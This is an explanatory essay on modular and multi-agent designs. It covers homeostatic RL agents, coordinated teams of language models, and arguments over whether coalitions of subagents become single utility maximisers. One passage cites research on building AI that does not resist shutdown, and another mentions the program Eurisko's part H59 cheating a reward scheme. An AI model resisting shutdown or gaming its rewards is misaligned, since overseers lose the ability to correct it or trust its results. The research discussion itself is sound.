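The left half of a modular retina network, like the visual system, does a job without needing a goal. It isn't scored separately, because selection acts on the whole network's answers. A network with many modules may therefore still act as one agent. Conversely, two drives that pulled an agent in different directions might share most of their units, and a search for dense clusters would then miss them.

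To find a subagent, researchers would have to change the circumstances and watch what the part does. If they blocked the part's usual way of getting a result, it might find another way if it had a goal, even if that made the network worse at its task. A detector would keep giving the same output for the same four pixels.

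## Do artificial agents perform better with a central controller?

Researchers can build an agent out of subagents, so they don't have to search for them. They can give each subagent a goal and compare the combined agent with an undivided one on the same task.

### Four needs in one body

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, simulated an agent with four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration. It had to keep each level near a target of 5. The levels started at 0.5 and fell slightly with every step. The agent moved around a grid where four resources were concentrated in different places, and it could detect only what was on its own square and the eight around it. It had 30,000 steps to learn.

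Both versions of the agent learned to estimate how much reward each move would bring. One was a single learner, rewarded for reducing its overall distance from the four targets. The other, the modular agent, had four learners, each rewarded only for its own level. Both had the same number of adjustable weights, about 1.09 million. The modular agent added up its four learners' estimates for each move and chose the move with the highest total. Here is an example with two learners and invented numbers.

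| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food learner's estimate | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Water learner's estimate | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 7 | 2 |

The agent goes east, although neither learner rates that move highest. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such subagents as competing when the agent selects an action. But if they only competed, the strongest estimate would determine the move, and the agent would go north or south.

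The addition is a minimal arbiter, because it determines which way the body moves and no learner can override the result. Dulberg and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars for the rule, and that paper calls the part that does the adding a central arbitrator. Both agents therefore have a centre, but the single learner combines the four needs before learning, while the modular agent combines them only when it has to move. A body needs some such step. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026), which puts several learners inside each robot, also requires a mechanism that fuses their preferred actions into one.

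### Where the single learner caught up

A learning agent has to try moves that don't look best, or it may never find anything better. Programmers usually make it move at random for a while. The single learner did better the longer this random period lasted, and came close to the modular agent only when the researchers tuned the period carefully. With hardly any random moves, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each learner in the modular agent makes the others explore. When the food learner's estimates prevail, the water learner ends up in places its own estimates would never have led it to.

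Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one level at 20, which neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single learner was badly disrupted and did not clearly recover.

The reward formula may explain part of this difference. For each modular learner, distance is the square of the gap between its level and the target. For the single learner, it is the square root of the sum of the four gaps' fourth powers. Suppose one level improves from 2 away from its target to 1 away. If the other levels are on target, either formula gives a reward of 3. But if another level is stuck 15 away, the modular learner still gets 3 and the single learner gets about 0.03. If the researchers kept using the published formula when they held a level fixed, the single learner had very little reward left to learn from. A fairer comparison would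 have given the single learner the sum of the four separate rewards.

The team's later article, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports simulations in various environments. Modular agents again explored without being programmed to, coped better when the environment changed, and kept their levels steadier as the number of needs grew. The article attributes the last two results to this exploration and to more efficient representations.

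Dulberg and colleagues also suggested replacing the addition with an arbiter that learns how much weight to give each drive. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) tests such an arbiter, which divides control among modules in shares that add up to one. On average, the modular design beat a centralised network on tasks with competing objectives. Its arbiter learned to give most control to one module at a time, but that didn't guarantee that it switched at the right moment. The comparison rests on only three to six training runs.

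Dividing a problem between controllers can leave each with fewer options. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025) describes a simulated plant that sorts material and presses it into bales. A single controller has to choose among 22 combinations of a sorting mode and a pressing action, whereas with separate controllers, one would choose from two modes and the other from eleven actions. But this requires knowing where to divide the problem. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023), a divided system learned its task in under two million steps, while a single learner took about thirty million. The paper calls the comparison unfair because the researchers had told the divided system where each subtask began and ended. In Marengo and Dosi's switch model, finding out where to divide the problem was harder than solving it.

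### Teams of language models

Language-model agents work through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 configurations. Single agents and teams had the same reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt.

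In an independent team, the agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. A decentralised team debated in rounds until it reached a consensus, which makes it a coalition. In a centralised team, a coordinator divided up the work, checked the results and combined them. A hybrid team had a coordinator and also let the agents message one another. None of the teams was a market, because no agent kept any gains of its own.

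The table shows how often single agents succeeded, and how much higher or lower each team's success rate was in relative terms.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Decentralised team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
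| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

On the sixth set, command-line tasks, independent teams gained 2 per cent and centralised teams lost 19 per cent. Across all the tasks, decentralised teams succeeded 47.7 per cent of the time, single agents 46.6 per cent, centralised teams 46.3 per cent and independent teams 37 per cent. Checking the agents' work evidently mattered a good deal, but it mattered much less whether a coordinator or the other agents did it.

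Records of the agents' work suggest why the results varied so much. To build a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third to craft the wall. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could study a company's filings while another followed the news and a third assessed its operations.

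Kim and colleagues also estimated how much each arrangement amplified errors. Counting a single agent as 1, they put centralised teams at 4.4, decentralised teams at 7.8 and independent teams at 17.2. These figures come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' records and measure extra work caused by coordination failures, not wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of the time and single agents 53 per cent, so the amplification in failure rate was only about 1.2. The larger figures also had no significant effect of their own on success once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams. The rate at which agents left out something already established is clearer evidence that checking helps. It was 24 per cent in independent teams, 11 per cent in decentralised teams and 8 per cent in centralised ones.

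### What a message costs

The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the tokens that agents use to message one another as internal transaction costs. It compares a single agent to a firm working alone, a team of agents to a corporate hierarchy, and the wider world of agents to an open market.

Kim's experiments fixed the token budget, so systems that took more turns had fewer tokens for each one. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralised team about 28, and a hybrid team 44. Spread evenly, 4,800 tokens come to 667 per turn for the single agent, 173 for the centralised team and 108 for the hybrid team. The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. A curve fitted to the results predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten.

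However, only some messages are transaction costs in Coase's sense. An agent that asks who is covering a company's revenue is arranging the work, while one that reports the revenue to the coordinator is delivering part of the product. Communication tokens, as He and colleagues define them, include both kinds of message. A decentralised team also uses tokens on messages but isn't a hierarchy, so the comparison with a corporation fits only some teams.

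Coase's rule for the size of a firm carries over more easily. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends judging a larger team by the marginal effect of the extra agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) instead tracks the average number of tokens per agent in teams that develop applications. This average fell until there were about eight agents and then rose. That doesn't show that eight is the best number, because total use can rise while the average falls. If four agents use 100,000 tokens each and eight use 80,000 each, the total rises from 400,000 to 640,000. The four extra agents are worth adding only if the application improves, or arrives sooner, by enough to justify the extra 240,000 tokens.

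### Interdependence and disturbance

According to Williamson's theory, a common authority should help most where parts depend on each other and often have to adjust together. At first sight, the team results fit this badly. The coordinator did worse than the debate in crafting, which has the most tightly linked steps, and slightly better in financial analysis, where the work divides easily.

But a single agent did better at crafting than any of the teams. This fits Baldwin's account of the smithy, where the hammer blows are so closely connected that nobody should draw a boundary between them. Williamson's question about who should govern a boundary applies only where one exists. A single agent is therefore a poor stand-in for a mind with an arbiter, because it keeps everything in one memory and has no separate parts to direct.

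The explanation also has a weakness. Kim and colleagues scored how complex and sequential each set of tasks was, and financial analysis (0.41) and crafting (0.42) scored almost the same. They attributed the opposite results to how well the work divides, but they judged this from the agents' records after seeing which systems had performed better.

Of the study's tasks, web research comes closest to a changing environment, and agents did better on it with debate than with a coordinator. Hayek might have expected this, since an agent that reaches a dead end can usually try another page without the other agents having to change their plans. But the experiments didn't separately vary how often a surprise for one agent forced another to revise its work. Researchers could do this with Decker and Lesser's method.

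The experiments test asset specificity even less. Most of the teams consisted of copies of one model, so any agent could replace any other at the start. An agent becomes harder to replace as it works, because it has read things the others haven't. But nobody measured how much a team would lose by swapping it for a fresh copy.

Opportunism played little part in these results, because the agents in a team all worked towards the same outcome and none was scored individually. The mistakes that coordinators caught came from agents having too little information or too few tokens. The results are therefore evidence about bounded rationality.

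### Is a team of models like one mind?

Some teams come close to being a single thinker. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) analyses teams in which specialised models write successive parts of one answer, each seeing everything written before its turn. The agents in Kim's teams were more separate, since each had its own memory and could tell another only what fit in a message. The parts of a brain are far more connected than those agents, at least within a module, and they can't act separately because they share a body.

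One result may still carry over to minds. On the web research tasks, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models within a team. With models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, the team with the weak coordinator even beat an all-strong team, by 42 per cent to 32. Mixing made OpenAI's and Google's centralised teams do worse than all-strong ones. An arbiter may not need to be as capable as the parts it directs, and a theory of the mind needs this to be true if it is to avoid a homunculus.

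Stronger models seem to gain less from working in teams. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash improved in teams of up to seven agents, while decentralised teams of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size. Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time, and call this their most robust finding. However, only the finding that teams do better where single agents also do better survived their strictest statistical checks. The evidence that extra agents help less as single agents improve was only suggestive. OpenAI's models were a clear exception in financial analysis, where they succeeded 46.5 per cent of the time alone and 79 per cent of the time in centralised teams.

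The small token budget may also have favoured single agents. A team limited to 4,800 tokens uses much of its budget on messages between its members. With a hundred times as many tokens, the same messages would take up only a small share, and a job might outgrow one agent's context window. A more capable model can do more by itself before it reaches that limit, but people may also give it larger jobs.

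## Does pressure for capability turn many drives into one agent?

Some AI researchers argue that greater capability would also make the parts inside a single agent act as one. If hunger and fear pass up an exchange that would benefit both, the animal is wasting something, and an animal that made the exchange would do better. Evolution, training or the agent's own efforts should therefore push its parts to make every such exchange. Parts that had done so would together behave like an expected-utility maximiser, an agent whose choices one can always describe as maximising the probability-weighted value of one utility function. (A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.)

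### A committee whose members have vetoes

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, at first argued that capable systems need not end up this way. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. It isn't indifferent, because an indifferent agent would swap freely. Yet nobody can drain its money by selling it a series of swaps that leads back to where it started, because its preferences never run in a circle.

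Wentworth showed that a committee can reproduce any preferences of this kind if each member has a utility function and can veto any change. The pizza agent needs two members, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushrooms. A financial market similarly has no utility function of its own but is very hard to exploit. Whether it accepts an offer depends on which traders are rich, and that depends on its past trades. Wentworth guessed that humans behave more like such a committee than like a single maximiser.

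### A contract to waive the vetoes

Nate Soares, another AI researcher, persuaded Wentworth that such a committee wastes opportunities. In one example from *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (Soares, 2023), a market made up of Alice and Bob receives two offers. The first would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first offer, and Bob vetoes the second. But if they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would end up with one more pepper than they started with.

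*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) develops this into a general argument, using the example of its two authors sharing a pizza. Each author's enjoyment of each topping is given as a number.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David share one pizza and can trade it for another when someone makes an offer, but either can veto a trade. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. No utility function fits this behaviour. If the pair's lack of preference between two pizzas meant equal utility, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, yet both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

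Suppose John and David start each evening with cheese and receive two offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. Before the offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on changing mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on changing anchovy to pepperoni. The table shows how nine typical evenings would end.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Average enjoyment, each |
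|---|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.11 |
| With the contract | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2.22 |

The contract turns one mushroom pizza into a pepperoni one and leaves the number of anchovy pizzas unchanged. The pair now always ranks pepperoni above anchovy, anchovy above mushroom and mushroom above cheese, as a single person with one utility function might.

The same contract would be unfair if pepperoni offers were twice as common as each of the others. David would lose anchovy pizzas more often than he gained them, and his average enjoyment wouldn't rise at all. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the waivers random. In this case, David tosses a coin once, in advance, and gives up his veto only if it lands heads. The expected number of anchovy pizzas then stays the same, and both men gain on average. (If it lands tails, they treat anchovy and pepperoni as tied, which a utility function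 can also describe.)

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the parts of any system with this kind of gap have a reason to sign another contract, and that this reason disappears only once a utility function describes the whole system.

### What the contract takes for granted

Suppose David has his anchovy pizza, someone offers pepperoni, and he now wants his veto back. If nothing stops him from using it, John has no reason to give up his own, and the contract fails. Using the veto would gain David one unit tonight, but if John then ended the deal, David would lose a ninth of a unit on each later evening. So he does better to keep his word only if he expects more than nine further evenings. Two friends may well expect that, but hunger and fear would need some way to recognise a broken deal and respond to it.

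If negotiating and checking the contract took more than a ninth of a unit an evening from each man, they would be better off with their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell say that most economists think real markets don't act like a single agent. If that is right, someone could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts, so they jokingly ask why economists aren't rich. Coase's transaction costs are one answer.

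John and David must also agree on how likely each offer is, or they may disagree about whether the contract is fair. And they have to think of the contract. In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth remarks that no argument will persuade a pancreas and a thalamus to trade energy on the side. Soares accepts that many existing systems pass up gains, but he expects smarter parts to find them.

Even people who can foresee an event may leave it out of a contract. *More is Less* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2024) explains this by treating a contract as a reference point for what each side feels entitled to, so a clause about one event may affect how they negotiate over other events. This effect could stop John and David from writing every topping into their contract, but it seems less likely to affect a drive like hunger, which has no sense of entitlement.

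In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, Elliott Thornley objects that an agent can avoid waste without completing its preferences. If it knows that accepting the anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, it can accept the anchovy for that reason and still have no general preference between anchovy and mushroom. If it can't look ahead, it may miss the pepperoni, but it won't know this and so has no reason to change. Thornley had a practical interest in the question because he had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that wouldn't resist being shut down. One reply was that an agent following his rule completes its preferences anyway, one decision at a time.

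Thornley concludes that the argument applies best where a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell also mention this case, and suggest that evolution or the training of a neural network could take the designer's place. Neither process needs foresight, because both can favour whatever happened to work. Neither needs enforcement, because if evolution built David without a veto on pepperoni, he would have no promise to break.

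### One utility function without an arbiter

After signing the contract, John and David still have different tastes, and neither can give the other orders. They are a coalition that behaves like one person. An arbiter with a fixed ranking of toppings would produce the same pizzas. The convergence argument is therefore about how an agent behaves and doesn't settle how it is organised. The models of self-control had the same ambiguity, since a supervisor or a contest could produce the same ranking of menus.

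The argument from voluntary contracts even weakens the case for a central authority, because it depends on contracts that take almost no effort to arrange and enforce. Parts of a mind that could bargain so easily would have little use for an arbiter. If contracts were harder to arrange or enforce, an arbiter might help, but the argument would no longer show that the parts would act as one.

### Ngo's coalitions

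Richard Ngo thinks capable agents may stay coalitions in their behaviour too. He starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under assumptions that look reasonable, a larger expected-utility maximiser formed from several smaller ones must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to share, and each cares only about how many they get themselves and values every cake equally. If the combined agent gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.6 and Bob's 0.4, each cake adds more to the total when Alice gets it, so she gets all ten. If Bob's weight is larger, he gets all ten. If the weights are equal, every division gives the same total, and the slightest bribe could get the agent to give all the cakes to one of them. No weights make the agent prefer a fair split. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cakes, but the loser would want to back out.

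The weighted sum also requires someone to know Alice's and Bob's utilities, and both can lie if the only way to find out is to ask them. Ngo therefore looks for procedures in which each party does best by following the rules, as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. He also wants the parties to bargain over procedures instead of outcomes, because they can't foresee every decision they will face. For the same reason, Williamson's firms settle who decides instead of listing every event in a contract.

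Ngo suggests a different procedure for each part of an agent's thinking. He proposes a prediction market for beliefs, in which subagents bet on what will happen, and an auction for actions. If an agent followed the plan with the highest claimed value, a subagent whose plan was worth 6 could claim 10 and beat an honest rival whose plan was worth 8. In the auction, a subagent pays what it bids and receives the reward its plan earns, so the one that bid 10 would lose 4.

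He favours settling disagreements about values by a vote in which each option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each, and each values its own favourite option at 10 and the other's at 0. If each votes for its favourite, both can expect 5, so both have a reason to switch to a compromise worth 7 to each. But the prospect of a compromise also tempts subagents to start from extreme positions.

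Ngo calls these ideas half-formed, and they have a serious problem as an account of minds. The auction works only if subagents have something of their own to lose, and most parts of a mind don't. A designer could give the parts private accounts, but the parts could then cheat, as Eurisko's H59 did.

### Could one agent do what a coalition would?

Some readers defended the single maximiser. One pointed out that cakes may cost more to deliver to one person than to the other. Suppose delivery costs $1 a cake for one and $2 for the other, neither yet knows which, and they have $12 in total. Equal shares would give them four cakes each. An agent that gave all the cakes to the cheaper person would deliver twelve, so each could expect six on average. Ngo agreed that this works for idealised agents, but replied that in practice each person has a reason to misreport the costs, and whoever turns out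 to be more expensive has a reason to leave.

Another reader argued that two agents who merge should want to take every available mutual gain. Any merger that achieves this produces a single maximiser, though the parties may need to toss a coin to choose which one. This is a strong reply to the cake example, where the problem arises largely because each extra cake is worth as much as the last. If each extra cake brought less enjoyment, maximising an equally weighted sum of the agents' utilities would split the cakes equally. But the reply assumes that the parties can be honest and keep the deal, which Ngo doubts.

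A third reader thought there was no need to design an agent as a coalition, because a single agent could work out what a coalition of its parts would endorse, and do that. This would work if the agent could inspect its parts to find out what each wanted. If it had to rely on their reports, it would need something like Ngo's auctions and votes to get honest ones, and it would then be hard to distinguish from a coalition.

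### Conflict in a mind with one purpose

In Ngo's picture, the parts start with different goals. *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* (Livnat and Pippenger, 2006) shows mathematically that conflict can arise even in a system with a single purpose. When physiological limits restrict the possible designs, the best one can consist of "selfish" agents that conflict. Conflict inside an animal therefore doesn't require selection to act on the parts separately.

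An invented example shows how a limit could have this effect. An animal has a feeding part that detects only berries and an alarm part that detects only foxes, because a connection between them would use too much energy. Each part pushes the legs one way, and the animal moves in the direction of the stronger push. A few berries are worth 2, many are worth 8, and a fox subtracts 6. The four combinations in the table are equally likely.

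| Situation | Gain from approaching | Feeding part ignores foxes | Feeding part allows for foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few berries, no fox | 2 | Approaches | Stays away |
| Few berries, fox | −4 | Stays away | Stays away |
| Many berries, no fox | 8 | Approaches | Approaches |
| Many berries, fox | 2 | Approaches | Stays away |
| Average gain | | 3 | 2 |

In the third column, the feeding part looks selfish because it pushes with the full value of the berries, even towards a fox, and would get more berries if the alarm part stopped working. In the last column, it is more considerate and subtracts 3, the average loss from a fox, from its push. The animal does worse, because the alarm part already allows for foxes when they appear.

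This animal approaches exactly when the benefit of the berries outweighs the harm from the fox, so its behaviour fits one utility function perfectly. Its parts oppose each other, but the animal misses no available gain. With other limits, even the best design would make mistakes.

Time can also be a limit. *Selection processes for subagents* (2022) suggests that a brain might benefit from several goal-seeking processes working in parallel when the best policy depends on something it can't yet observe and it will have to act fast. A goalkeeper who prepares to dive both ways before a penalty saves time in much the same way, but she doesn't need parts with different goals to do it.

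### A chooser with two advisers

Mutations are another reason evolution might favor a divided mind. *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) compares two designs, each with three modules. In the unitary design, all three modules connect directly with one another, so a mutation in any of them changes what the animal does. In the modular design, two modules each recommend an action, and the third follows whichever recommendation is closer to its own choice.

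Suppose an animal should flee when a predator comes within 20 metres. One adviser recommends 20, but a mutation has changed the other's recommendation to 5. If the chooser's own figure is 15, it follows the first adviser, whose figure is closer, and the mutation does no harm. Even if the chooser's figure were badly wrong, it would be choosing between two good recommendations as long as both advisers were sound. If each module independently has a 1 per cent chance of carrying a harmful mutation, about 3 per cent of unitary animals will behave wrongly. At most 0.03 per cent of modular ones will, because at least two of their modules must be faulty.

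Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment the modular population grows faster in the long run, even if modularity saves no energy. When the environment fluctuates, the unitary design has an advantage because they assume it can respond to smaller changes. The modular design still wins if it is precise enough, but loses if it is very imprecise.

Bisin and Iantchev also calculated how common disagreement between modules would become in one numerical example. In a stable environment, 63 per cent of the population had modules that disagreed, but nearly all the animals behaved correctly, because selection removed only the disagreements that affected behaviour. When the environment switched every generation, the share rose to 78 per cent, and between 45 and 90 per cent of animals behaved wrongly in each generation. They interpret this as useful diversification, since some animals are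 already suited to the next change, although it may benefit the population without helping the animals whose behaviour is wrong for the current environment.

The modular design does better in a stable environment because it has a spare part. Duplicate instruments make an aircraft safer for the same reason, and they aren't subagents. The advisers have no goals to bargain over and differ only in what they recommend. The chooser is an arbiter, although it can be as faulty as its advisers. The model therefore gives a reason why evolution might keep an arbiter and two separate advisers instead of merging everything, but it doesn't compare an arbiter with a coalition.

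### Bargaining or rewriting

The case for convergence is strongest where something can rewrite the parts. A training process that scored John and David on their combined enjoyment would weaken any veto that lowered the score, and neither man would have to trust the other. Gradient descent works roughly like this, because it adjusts all the parts to reduce one shared error. Where each part keeps its own reward and nothing can rewrite the parts, convergence depends on whether they can enforce their bargains. Greater intelligence may help them find both better bargains and ways to cheat.

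Limits on computation mainly affect how many parts an agent has. A more capable agent may have more energy and wiring, so it could connect the feeding part to the alarm. But it would still have to use those resources where they help most, and simply adding the two parts' pushes together may already work well enough. Greater capability could then remove the animal's mistakes without removing its separate drives.

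Convergence is harder to complete when circumstances change, because training removes only the waste that affects the score in situations that come up. If nobody offers anchovy during training, the vetoes on it survive, and John and David will disagree about the first anchovy pizza they meet. A contract that doesn't cover anchovy has the same weakness. A chooser, or a voting rule they had agreed in advance, could settle the new case at once, so an agent that often meets new situations has a reason to keep one or the other.
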